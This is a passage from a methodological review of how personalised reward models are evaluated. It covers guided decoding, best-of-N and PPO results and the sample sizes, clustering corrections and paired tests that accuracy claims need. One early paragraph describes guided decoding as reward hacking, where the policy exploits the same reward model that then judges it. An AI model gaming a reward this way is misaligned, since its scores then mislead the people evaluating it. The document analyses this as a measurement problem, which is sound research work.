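Earlier work on guided decoding reported much greater success. Rezk and colleagues trace this to researchers using the same reward model to guide the policy and to judge the result. They repeated the procedure on Pref-LaMP, counting how often each reward model preferred the title it had guided to the unguided one:

| Reward model | Share of titles it preferred to the unguided ones, 7B policy (%) | Gain in ROUGE-1 over no reward |
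|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | +0.50 |
| GenARM | 99.8 | −0.29 |
| LoRe-Alt | 96.3 | −4.39 |
| LoRe | 73.7 | +0.51 |
| VPL | 48.4 | −7.89 |

This test is circular, a problem that target accuracy avoids. Guided decoding searches for text that the reward model rates highly, so a high win rate mainly shows that the search succeeded. Rezk and colleagues call the high win rates severe reward hacking. The fall in ROUGE-1 supports that description for LoRe-Alt, but the ordinary model's titles improved slightly, so its win rate shows only that the test is uninformative.

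### Unfinished text

Guided decoding also needs a reward after every token, but most reward models are trained only on complete responses. A reward model can therefore rank finished responses well and still be a poor guide to the next token. For example, if a response to the user who liked short answers begins "You can get a refund", nobody can tell yet whether it will be short or long, so even a perfect model of her taste gives no good reason to favour one next word over another.

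Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that GenARM, which is trained to rate single tokens, showed the same gap between accuracy and generation. But GenARM gets no information about the user, and on TLDR it ranked pairs barely better than chance, so this one weak example can't show that token-by-token training fails to solve the problem.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao provide a more direct comparison, because they used the same scorer for best-of-N selection and for guided decoding. They sampled many candidate responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy, measured each one's word overlap with the user's own text, and trained a small network to predict that overlap from the policy's internal states. In best-of-N selection, the network beat four general reward models on all nine data sets and kept improving as the number of candidates grew. When it guided decoding, it recovered only part of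 that gain, and because the scorer was the same, the shortfall came from how they used it.

Their estimate overstates what selection could achieve, because they chose the candidate that best matches the user's text after looking at that text. Rezk and colleagues did not test best-of-N, so their findings apply only to guided decoding. Accuracy may still be a good guide for a developer who has the resources to generate several candidates.

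### The evidence from Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues tested best-of-N and reinforcement learning. They took six ordinary reward models and used each to choose among 16 responses from a policy with half a billion parameters. They then trained the same policy with each reward model by PPO, without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A larger language model judged how well the responses covered the points that each user wanted. The accuracy and the scores below are averages over the three subject areas:

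| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5 | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9 | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8 | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| Starting policy | – | 0.1363 | 0.1363 |

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personalised test sets, the correlations were at most 0.09 and 0.14. The most accurate reward model produced the best responses with both methods, but the least accurate one came second with both. Excluding the least accurate model raises the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90.

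Ma and colleagues also report NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. It reached 0.92 for best-of-N, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for the earlier test sets. With their formula and six models, any ranking that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. The high value therefore comes almost entirely from one correct placement, which would happen by chance one time in six.

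The PPO results also look unstable. Training with Skywork-8B raised the score on lifestyle questions from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered the score on society questions from 0.14 to 0.02. Some of these policies seem to have collapsed, and the ranking may depend on which ones did.

A more basic limitation is that none of the six reward models received any information about the user. Ma and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models that do well on personalised pairs also help produce responses that suit the user. They also trained five kinds of personalised reward model, but did not include them in this comparison. The correlations therefore don't show whether a model that adapts more accurately to context steers a policy better.

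### Six models and eight methods

The two groups' figures differ less than their conclusions do. Rezk and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.36 on TLDR for the smallest policy, almost the same as the 0.37 that Ma and colleagues found with PPO and took as support for relying on accuracy.

Neither figure is precise enough to support a strong conclusion, because the sample is again only a handful of reward models. If n is their number, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

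tanh( artanh(correlation) ± 1.96 × s ),

where s is √(1.06 / (n − 3)) for Spearman's correlation and √(0.437 / (n − 4)) for Kendall's tau. This gives:

| Comparison | n | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR, 135M policy (Kendall) | 8 | 0.31 | −0.32 to 0.75 |
| TLDR, 360M policy (Kendall) | 8 | 0.08 | −0.51 to 0.62 |
| Personalized RewardBench, best-of-N (Spearman) | 6 | 0.26 | −0.72 to 0.89 |
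| Personalized RewardBench, PPO (Spearman) | 6 | 0.37 | −0.65 to 0.91 |

The approximation is rough for so few models, but one can check it by counting the 720 possible orders of six models. If accuracy were unrelated to the outcome, a correlation of at least 0.26 would occur 33 per cent of the time, and one of at least 0.37 would occur 25 per cent of the time. Significance at the usual 5 per cent level would require a correlation of at least 0.89 with six models, or a tau of at least 0.64 with eight methods.

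Ma and colleagues reply that the rankings are statistically robust because they measured each model's accuracy on 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject area, which gives intervals of only about three points either way. These intervals measure the uncertainty in the accuracy of the six models tested, not how well the correlation would predict the behaviour of a seventh. They also leave the order of the six uncertain, since Skywork-1B and Skywork-3B differ by only 0.1 points.

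The same reasoning applies to Rezk and colleagues' repeated runs and larger policies. Three runs of LoRe still count as one method, and steering a second policy with the same eight rewards adds no new reward to the comparison. Their data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one between target accuracy and policy accuracy. So nobody has shown that accuracy works as a selection criterion for guided decoding, but they have not shown that it fails either. Their direct comparisons with simple baselines are more convincing than their correlations.

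### Policies trained on personalised rewards

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to train one policy that reads a user's history, rather than a separate policy for every user, and several have now done so. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a reward model that reads three of a user's past choices and writes out its reasoning before giving a rating. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 2.95 out of 5 for personal fit before training and 3.35 after reinforcement learning on this reward, according to three language-model judges. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 3.16. The improvement is well outside the reported error, but that error comes from repeating the evaluation five times, not the training. *P-GenRM* also doesn't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from personalisation.

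*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on rewards from a simulator that takes a user's history as input, and reports better results than with general reward models. The simulator's rewards correlate at 0.70 with users' real ratings. The better results suggest that fitting a reward to a user can help in training, but the paper tests only one such simulator, so it doesn't show whether a more accurate one would help more.

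The closest thing to a test of whether the score predicts behaviour comes from simulated control tasks. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports both target accuracy and the success of the resulting policies for users not seen in training. Its two new methods beat VPL on both measures. This is consistent with accuracy predicting behaviour, but the comparison covers only three methods, and the policies don't produce text.

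Other papers use a different kind of reward from the one that target accuracy tests. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry reward models often encouraged long answers and stock phrases, and replaced these models with one that writes critiques. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) has a language model rate each response against the user's own criteria. But researchers still use target accuracy to test new conditional reward models. Wang and colleagues, for instance, compare theirs with earlier ones by accuracy on three sets of simulated users.

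### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing study would need many more conditional reward models. About 30 would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true Spearman correlation of 0.5, and about 60 would be needed to estimate it to within 0.2. The models would have to differ in design or training data, because repeated runs of one method add little. Each should be used to steer the same policy by best-of-N, guided decoding and reinforcement learning, since accuracy may predict the outcome of one and not another. The baselines should include ordinary reward models and the same policy prompted with the user's examples.

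To test whether the score predicts behaviour, researchers could start with simulated users whose true rewards are known, as Wen and colleagues did for ordinary reward models. They could then rate every generated response without human readers. For a smaller selection of models, the real users who labelled the context pairs should compare responses without knowing which system wrote them.

A smaller experiment would keep one conditional reward model fixed and vary only its context: no pairs, three pairs from the target user, ten pairs from the target user, and ten pairs from a user with different tastes. Target accuracy should rise with the target user's own pairs and fall with the other user's. The researchers would then check whether the target user's preference for the generated responses changes in the same way. Because the reward model, policy and guidance method stay the same, differences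 between methods could not explain the result. If accuracy rose by 20 points and users noticed no difference, that would be much stronger evidence against relying on accuracy than a weak correlation among eight methods.

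## How many target pairs and users one accuracy figure needs

A 20-point change in accuracy would show up in almost any test of reasonable size. Most reported differences are smaller, and whether they can be distinguished from chance depends on how many target pairs and users went into each figure.

Researchers choose the number of target pairs and users in two ways. One is to fix a small number of target pairs per task and average over many tasks. Kobalczyk and colleagues test NP-BTL with 20 target pairs per task, but use only eight or nine when they train a policy, because a policy takes more memory. Such numbers suit the training procedure and the hardware, but they don't guarantee a precise score. The other way is to choose the precision first and then calculate how many pairs it requires, as pollsters do. This seems uncommon. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*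 (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 papers introducing benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which reported any statistics.

Twenty pairs per task can be plenty for an average over many users, and far too few for a claim about one of them.

### Independent pairs

Let p be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right of all the pairs the test could have included. The researcher scores n of these pairs, drawn independently. Each scored pair contributes 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and such a number has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n of them divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the measured accuracy is

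standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

This is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. With enough pairs, the measured accuracy lands within 1.96 standard errors of the truth in about 95 per cent of tests, which is why researchers often report an interval of 1.96 standard errors either way. Turning the formula round gives the number of pairs needed for an interval that extends a distance h on each side:

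n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

At a true accuracy of 75 per cent, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 288 pairs, one of 3 points requires 800, and one of 1 point requires 7,200. Making the interval five times narrower always requires 25 times as many pairs.

For a single user with 20 target pairs and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 8.9 points and the interval extends about 17 points either way. The model could be nearly perfect for this user or only moderately better than guessing.

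### The Wilson interval

With so few pairs, even that wide interval is unreliable. Its formula assumes that the measured accuracy is normally distributed, and computes the standard error from the measured accuracy instead of the true one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such error bars are usually much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case, a model that gets 20 out of 20 pairs right has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100 per cent.

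The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true accuracy p for which the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors, where each standard error comes from that p instead of from the measured value. If q is the measured accuracy and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

( q + z²/2n ± z × √( q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The formula pulls the centre of the interval towards 50 per cent, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when it is large:

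| Pairs right | Simple interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55.2 to 104.8 | 49.0 to 94.3 |
| 16 of 20 | 62.5 to 97.5 | 58.4 to 91.9 |
| 20 of 20 | 100 to 100 | 83.9 to 100 |
| 225 of 300 | 70.1 to 79.9 | 69.8 to 79.6 |

Arawjo compared methods by simulation and recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 items. He warns against using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the test items from the sample, on fewer than 100 items. His software reports no statistics below 15 items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a quick substitute for the Wilson interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers to the count and then uses the simple formula. For 16 right out of 20, this gives an interval of 57.7 to 92.3 per cent.

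These intervals all assume that the pairs are independent. That assumption is reasonable for one user's randomly drawn pairs, but fails when a test takes many pairs from each of several users.

### Many users

A conditional reward model usually works better for some people than for others. People with common or consistent tastes are easier to predict. If a test happens to include several of them, their pairs raise the score, and collecting more pairs from the same people won't correct the error.

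Let a be the model's true accuracy for one user, and let m be the average of a over all the users the researcher cares about. Two quantities then determine the uncertainty. The between-user variance B is the variance of a from user to user. The average within-user variance W is the average of a(1 − a), which comes from the luck of which pairs each user labelled. A user's measured accuracy on n scored pairs varies for both reasons, so its variance over users is B + W/n. Averaging over U independently chosen users divides this by U:

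variance of the mean accuracy = B/U + W/(Un).

More pairs per user reduce only the second term, while more users reduce both.

For example, take a mean accuracy of 75 per cent and a between-user standard deviation of 10 points, so that most users have a true accuracy between 55 and 95 per cent. B is then 0.10² = 0.01. B and W always add up to m(1 − m), which is 0.1875 here, so W is 0.1775. A researcher who can afford 2,000 scored pairs could spread them over users in these ways:

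| Users | Scored pairs per user | B/U | W/(Un) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.00050 | 0.00009 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.00010 | 0.00009 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 1.0 |

The formula for independent pairs gives a standard error of 1.0 point in every row. With 20 users, a researcher who relied on it would report an interval 2.5 times too narrow. More labels from the same 20 users would not help much, because the standard error would still be 2.2 points even with unlimited pairs from each.

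The formula also shows how many users a stated precision takes. With the same mean and the same B, the numbers are roughly as follows:

| Scored pairs per user | Users for 5 points either way | For 3 points | For 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 152 | 422 | 3,800 |
| 20 | 29 | 81 | 725 |
| 100 | 18 | 50 | 450 |

Kobalczyk and colleagues' 20 pairs per task is a sensible number for measuring an average, provided the tasks come from enough different people. Using 100 pairs instead would give each user five times as much work but reduce the number of users needed by less than 40 per cent.

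### How much clustering matters in practice

Statisticians have long known that items from the same source carry overlapping information. They often write the effect as a multiplier on the variance for independent items, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ = B / (B + W).

This is another form of the two-term formula. In the example, ρ is 0.053, so the design effect with 100 pairs per user is 6.3, and 2,000 pairs from 20 users give as precise an estimate as about 320 independent pairs.

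Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well such calculations describe real evaluations of language models. One test used school maths problems in which several versions share a template and differ in details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much a small model's score varied. He also checked how often the usual 95 per cent interval, which treats the problems as independent, contained the right value:

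| Templates | Versions of each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Intervals containing the right value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 99 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51 |

With ten templates, the nominal 95 per cent interval missed the true value about half the time. The effect is this strong because a model that solves one version of a problem usually solves the others, so ρ is about 0.74. Preference pairs from one user are unlikely to be so similar. Qiu's second test, on programming tasks from 12 software projects, is probably closer to the preference-pair case. In that test ρ was typically 0.03, and taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of drawing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

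Other evaluations lie between these cases or beyond them. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for standard errors that were more than three times as large once the calculation allowed for repeated answers to the same question. Miller's paper brought this correction to language-model testing. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play games, intervals that allowed for repeated trials were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that did not.

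Fortunately, the correction is easy to apply to users. The researcher computes each user's accuracy, takes the standard deviation of these accuracies, and divides it by √U. The result includes both terms of the formula, without a separate estimate of B or W. It describes the average in which every user counts equally. (If the researcher pools all the pairs, users with more pairs count more, and the calculation needs weights.)

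This shortcut needs a reasonable number of users. *GYROval* (2026) notes that standard errors for clustered data tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and that the customary minimum is about 50. Qiu's results fit that rule. When he estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates, the intervals contained the right value 97 per cent of the time with 50 templates, 93 per cent with 20 and 85 per cent with ten. The TLDR comparison of personalised reward models, in which LoRe did so well, had only 31 new users.

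A developer who can't recruit 50 people can use earlier tests to estimate how much accuracy varies between users. Qiu used the public results of ten programming systems to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary. With tasks from two or more projects, the predictions for a typical system came within 3 per cent of the measured increase, and using three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten. The same approach should work for reward models. If an earlier model's accuracy varied by 10 points between users, 10 points is a reasonable planning figure for the next model, although Qiu found that the spread differed considerably between systems.

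B/U measures the uncertainty about users outside the test, so it drops out if the claim concerns only users who took part. This kind of correction applies whenever a test includes a large share of a finite pool, and Qiu found that ignoring it made predictions wrong by 13 to 35 per cent. In PRISM, users wrote their own prompts, so some of the variation between users may reflect how easy their pairs were. A large B therefore doesn't prove that the model captures some users' preferences better than others'.

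### Questions that need many pairs per user

Scoring two pairs per user gives the most precise average in the example, but almost no information about any one user. The model's measured accuracy for each user can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Even if its true accuracy were 75 per cent for every user, it would get both pairs wrong for one user in 16 on average, or about 60 in 1,000.

The spread of measured accuracies is therefore much larger than the true spread unless each user contributes many pairs. In the example, where the true standard deviation is 10 points, a researcher would see the following:

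| Scored pairs per user | Standard deviation of measured accuracies (points) | Share of their variance that is real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4 | 10 |
| 20 | 13.7 | 53 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 85 |

A developer who wants to find the users for whom the model fails, or to check that it works tolerably for nearly everyone, should prefer 100 users with 100 pairs each to 5,000 users with two. She also needs many pairs from a single user to tell whether that user would benefit from turning personalisation on. Only that user's own pairs count, so a half-width of 5 points again takes nearly 300 of them, and few people would label that many.

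Estimating B requires at least two pairs per user. The estimate is the variance of the users' measured accuracies minus the average of q(1 − q)/(n − 1), where q is a user's measured accuracy. Ma and colleagues' Personalized RewardBench has 2,830 pairs, each from a different user, which is an efficient way to measure average accuracy. At 75 per cent accuracy, the interval for the whole set extends 1.6 points either way. But with one pair per user, the data cannot show whether the model is similarly accurate for everyone or very good for some users and very poor for others.

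Splitting the target pairs into groups also raises the number required. If a quarter of 2,000 pairs conflict, accuracy on the conflicting pairs is measured on 500 pairs. Its standard error is about twice that of accuracy on the whole set, if the two accuracies are equal.

### Context pairs that drop out of the score

NP-BTL's test protocol complicates these calculations in three ways. The simplest is that the context pairs come out of the 20 target pairs and don't count towards the score, so n falls from 20 with no context pairs to 15 with five and 10 with ten.

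At a constant accuracy of 75 per cent, the standard error for one task would rise from 9.7 points to 13.7. In the experiment with the artificial population, accuracy rose so much that the standard error fell anyway, because the variance p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. A model that improved less would give its noisiest results where its developer most wants to see a benefit. Ten scored pairs are also fewer than Arawjo's minimum for reporting any statistics on a single user.

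The shrinking set does not bias accuracy averaged over many tasks if the researcher picks the context pairs at random, because the remaining pairs are then a random sample too. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest that future work should choose more informative context pairs. A program choosing them from the 20 would tend to take the conflicting ones. A smaller share of the remaining pairs would then be conflicting, and accuracy on them could rise even if the model had learned nothing about the user.

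Using the same target pairs for every context size solves this problem, because every point on the accuracy curve is then measured on the same pairs. If a user labels 30 pairs, up to ten can serve as context while the other 20 are always the targets. This requires ten more labels per user.

### Test pairs that many tasks share

A second complication is that the tasks draw on one pool of test pairs. In the UltraFeedback experiment on helpfulness and honesty, the pool has 3,509 pairs, enough for 175 tasks of 20 pairs each before any pair must be reused.

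Kobalczyk and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the number of test tasks, but it is not there. Their results for the artificial population allow a rough estimate. With five context pairs, they report an accuracy of 93.6 per cent, plus or minus 0.2. The 0.2 is presumably a standard error across tasks, as the error bars in their plots are. With 15 scored pairs, one task's accuracy has a standard deviation of at least 6.3 points, so a standard error that rounds to 0.2 would require about 640 tasks or more. These tasks would contain at least 12,800 target pairs, taken from a pool of 5,000.

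Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, studied the same practice in image classification, where researchers test few-shot learning on hundreds of tasks drawn from one collection of images. Each task contained 100 images, 25 as labelled examples and 75 as test items. A collection of textures had only 840 test images, so an average image appeared in about 70 of the 600 tasks. With one model, the usual calculation gave an accuracy of 79.6 ± 0.5 per cent. When Lafargue and colleagues allowed each image to appear only once, the result was 84.0 ± 4.5 per cent.

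The narrow interval correctly shows how much the average would change if someone drew another 600 tasks from the same 840 images, but not how much it would change with new images, which is usually what a reader wants to know. The wide interval slightly overstates the uncertainty about new images, because 840 images make at most eight tasks without reuse, and eight tasks use the images inefficiently. For a collection of 7.7 million drawings, the interval without reuse was the narrower one, because the researchers could draw far more than 600 tasks.

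The NP-BTL pool is large enough that this is a modest problem. Suppose a researcher drew 10,000 tasks with ten scored pairs each and the accuracy was 75 per cent. Treating all 100,000 scored pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. But the uncertainty from having only 3,509 different pairs can be as large as √(0.1875 / 3,509), or 0.7 points, and drawing more tasks will not reduce it. An error of that size is too small to explain the large gains from context that Kobalczyk and colleagues found, but it could easily produce a half-point difference between this pool and another.

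Because the users are simulated, a draw of 10,000 tasks includes many combinations of context and target pairs but not 10,000 people. The variance between real users therefore remains unknown.

Tests with real users can have the same problem. If 100 users all label the same 20 pairs, all 2,000 labels reflect whatever is unusual about those pairs, and recruiting more users will not average it out. Giving each user a different selection from a large pool avoids this, although some overlap is needed to find out which pairs users disagree on.

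### The luck of the context draw

Third, a user's score depends on which of her choices happen to be in the model's context. Lafargue and colleagues note that few-shot accuracy can change greatly with the choice of labelled examples.

This effect can be large in the artificial population, where half the pairs conflict. With one context pair, an ideal model's expected accuracy is 100 per cent if that pair conflicts and 75 per cent if it doesn't, so the standard deviation is 12.5 points. It falls to 8.3 points with three context pairs and 0.8 with ten, because a draw of ten almost always includes a conflicting pair.

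In the formula, this adds a third term. If C is the variance that the context draw causes for an average user, and the researcher tests each user with R separate context draws, the variance of the mean becomes approximately

B/U + C/(UR) + W/(Un).

With one draw per user, C becomes part of the differences between users' scores, so the standard error computed from those scores already includes it and the average needs no further correction. Claims about individual users do need one, because a low score may mean that the model cannot predict this person or that her three context pairs happened to be uninformative. Repeating the test with other context pairs from the same user distinguishes the two, and it takes computing time but no new target labels.

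Error bars in published tables often leave out most of these sources. Rezk and colleagues report the standard deviation over repeated training runs, which reflects chance in training but not in the choice of test users, because every run uses the same ones. On the full PRISM test set, the ordinary reward model scored 64.5 per cent, plus or minus 0.4. The 139 test users made about 2,000 choices, some of which served as context. Even if all of them had been used to measure accuracy, the standard error from the choice of pairs would be about 1.1 points for a single run, and differences between users would add to it.

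### The PRISM subset

Rezk and colleagues used a subset with one target pair for each of the 139 users because measuring policy accuracy took a lot of computation. The same model scored 77.9 per cent on this subset, 13.4 points more than on all the test pairs.

Sampling error is the obvious suspect, since 139 pairs are not many. With one pair per user, the pairs are independent if the users are, so the simple formula applies whatever the between-user variance. If the true accuracy is 64.5 per cent, the standard error is

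√( 0.645 × 0.355 / 139 ) = 0.041,

or 4.1 points. An ordinary unlucky sample could therefore miss by 8 points. A gap of 13.4 points is 3.3 standard errors, and a random sample would come out that high less than one time in 1,000. The Wilson interval around 77.9 per cent runs from 70.3 to 84.0 and excludes 64.5 by a wide margin. Averaging over three training runs doesn't rescue the explanation, because it can only make the sampling error smaller.

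The ordinary model has the largest gap of the nine reward models, so singling it out exaggerates the evidence. The probability is still below 1 per cent after multiplying it by nine to allow for this. All nine models scored higher on the subset, by 2.9 to 13.4 points and by 8.3 on average. This is weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be, since the models share the same 139 pairs and an easy sample would help them all, but it suggests that the pairs in the subset were easier.

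The 13-point gap most likely arose because the subset was not a random sample of the test pairs. Rezk and colleagues don't explain how they picked each user's pair. If they took the first one in each user's record, for example, and people's first choices are easier to predict than later ones, every model would do better on the subset. Weighting may also contribute, because one pair per user gives all users equal weight, while the full set gives more weight to users who made more choices. But weighting alone could cause a gap this large only if accuracy were far higher for users with few choices than for users with many.

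Rezk and colleagues point out that the ordinary model comes first on both the subset and the full set of test pairs, so their conclusion that personalisation failed on PRISM does not depend on the subset. Their contrast between VPL's policy accuracy and its target accuracy does depend on it, because VPL trails the ordinary model by 9.5 points on the subset but by only 4.2 on all the test pairs.

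## How many target pairs it takes to compare models, and how to divide scarce labels

Most developers use target pairs to choose between reward models or to check whether a conditional model beats the context-free baseline. If they score both models on the same pairs, comparing the models' accuracy can take far fewer pairs than estimating each model's accuracy separately to the same precision.

### The pairs that only one model gets right

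Suppose two models each predict the same 200 labels, with these results:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 125 | 27 |
| First model wrong | 13 | 35 |

The first model's accuracy is 76 per cent and the second's is 69. On 160 pairs the two models are both right or both wrong, and these pairs add the same amount to each score. The seven-point difference comes entirely from the other 40, the discordant pairs: (27 − 13) / 200 = 0.07. (On a discordant pair the two models disagree. On a conflicting pair two kinds of user disagree.)

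McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If the models were equally accurate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either model. Forty such pairs would then split at least as unevenly as 27 to 13 in 3.8 per cent of cases, so the difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Overlapping Wilson intervals for the two models, 69.6 to 81.4 per cent and 62.3 to 75.0 per cent, don't mean that the test found no difference between them. Each interval allows for the chance that the 200 pairs were unusually easy or hard, which would affect both models because they were tested on the same pairs. That chance would matter if the models had been tested on separate sets of 200 pairs. Two equally accurate models would then differ by seven points or more about 12 per cent of the time.

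### How many pairs a comparison needs

Let d be the discordant share and δ the true difference in accuracy. With n independent pairs, the standard error of the measured difference is √((d − δ²)/n), or roughly √(d/n) when δ is small. A test has 80 per cent power if it detects a true difference of size δ four times out of five. For that, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 to allow for bad luck. Solving for n gives

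n = 7.84 × d / δ².

If the models disagree on 20 per cent of pairs and differ by 5 points, the developer needs about 630 pairs. With separate sets, and accuracies of 75 and 80 per cent, she would need about 1,090 for each model. Other cases vary widely:

| Discordant share | Pairs to detect 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 314 | 78 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 627 | 157 |
| 40% | 7,840 | 1,254 | 314 |

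A paired test needs fewer pairs than each of two separate test sets only if the models tend to fail on the same pairs. If the errors of a 75 per cent model and an 80 per cent model were unrelated, d would be 0.35 and the paired test would need about 1,100 pairs, the same as each separate set. It would still halve the total labelling, because both models use one set.

Comparing a conditional model with and without its context can take far fewer pairs. If the context never turns a right answer into a wrong one, every discordant pair is one where the context corrected an error, and six such pairs are enough for significance (the chance of six fair coin tosses all landing the same way is 3.1 per cent). Five are not enough, however many other pairs the set contains.

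### When the pairs come in groups

McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, so a test with many pairs per user needs the same correction as a single accuracy figure, applied to the difference between the two models' accuracies for each user. If S is the standard deviation of these differences, the required number of users U is

U = 7.84 × S² / δ².

Some of the variation between users cancels in the subtraction, because a person whose choices are easy to predict raises both models' scores. The remaining variation is in how much one model beats the other. Suppose the true difference averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 10 points between users, each user has 20 scored pairs, and d is 0.2. Then S² is about 0.019, and the test needs 61 users and about 1,200 pairs, nearly twice the 630 that the simple formula gives.

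### What simulations recommend for small sets

Arawjo's simulations also covered paired right-or-wrong scores. For p-values, he recommends a variant of McNemar's test called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The ordinary exact test is slightly too cautious because the number of discordant pairs is always a whole number. In the example above, mid-p gives 2.7 per cent and the exact test gives 3.8.

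For an interval around the difference, he recommends the Bonett-Price method, which adds one to each discordant count and two to the number of pairs, then applies the usual formula. In the example, the counts become 28 and 14 out of 202, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 13.1 points. In the simulations, this method had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for small paired tests. No bootstrap interval for paired right-or-wrong scores reached its nominal coverage, even with 100 items.

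In one demonstration with real data, he ran eight prompts for a small language model on 120 support tickets, treated the results on all 120 as the truth, and repeatedly drew 20 tickets to simulate a small test. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt was wrong 43 per cent of the time. Waiting until two prompts' standard-error bars no longer overlapped didn't help, because that happened in only 0.1 per cent of draws.

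Eight prompts make 28 possible comparisons, so some differences will look significant by chance. Arawjo widens all the intervals by the Šidák correction, under which the whole set should contain every true difference 95 per cent of the time. Bootstrap intervals with this correction still missed at least one true difference in about 90 per cent of draws. Bonett-Price intervals did so in 0.6 per cent, but with 20 tickets they ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3 per cent of draws. With 80 tickets they did so in 97 per cent. (That is probably flattering, because 80 tickets are two thirds of the 120 that define the truth.)

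The correction for 28 comparisons raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.1, which doubles the number of pairs needed for 80 per cent power. A developer who only wants to know whether each of seven new models beats the current one should plan only those seven comparisons.

### A worked case with 373 and 156 pairs

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) reports more of its statistics than most papers do. Its reward models judge answers to questions based on retrieved documents, and should prefer a refusal when the documents don't contain the answer. The context is a set of passages rather than a person's past choices, but the arithmetic of comparing models is the same.

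Training the language model Ministral-8B on preference pairs raised its accuracy from 56.8 to 72.7 per cent on 373 general test pairs and from 56.4 to 91.7 per cent on 156 legal ones. The reported p-values, from the exact form of McNemar's test, are below 0.0001.

They also state the power of their tests to detect an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent: more than 99 per cent with 373 pairs and about 90 per cent with 156. They don't say what discordant share they assumed, and the answer depends heavily on it:

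| Discordant share | Power with 373 pairs (%) | Power with 156 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99 | 98 |
| 15% | over 99 | 90 |
| 20% | 99 | 80 |
| 30% | 94 | 63 |
| 50% | 78 | 42 |

Both claims hold if the models disagree on no more than about 15 per cent of pairs. That is low for two models with accuracies of 50 and 60 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on half the pairs, and the smaller test would miss a ten-point improvement more than half the time.

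The power calculation also treats the pairs as independent. Franzone and colleagues built the legal pairs from 100 questions and put about a tenth of the questions in the test set, so the 156 pairs seem to come from only about ten questions. Each question appears with six different sets of passages, and the pairs for each set compare the same four responses with one another. Even a correlation of 0.05 within a question would make the 156 pairs equivalent to about 90 independent ones, and with a discordant share of 20 per cent, the power would fall from 80 to 57 per cent.

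This doesn't undermine the main result, because a gain of 35 points would show up even in a test that counted each question only once. If the trained model did better on nine questions out of ten, a two-sided sign test across questions would give a p-value of 0.02.

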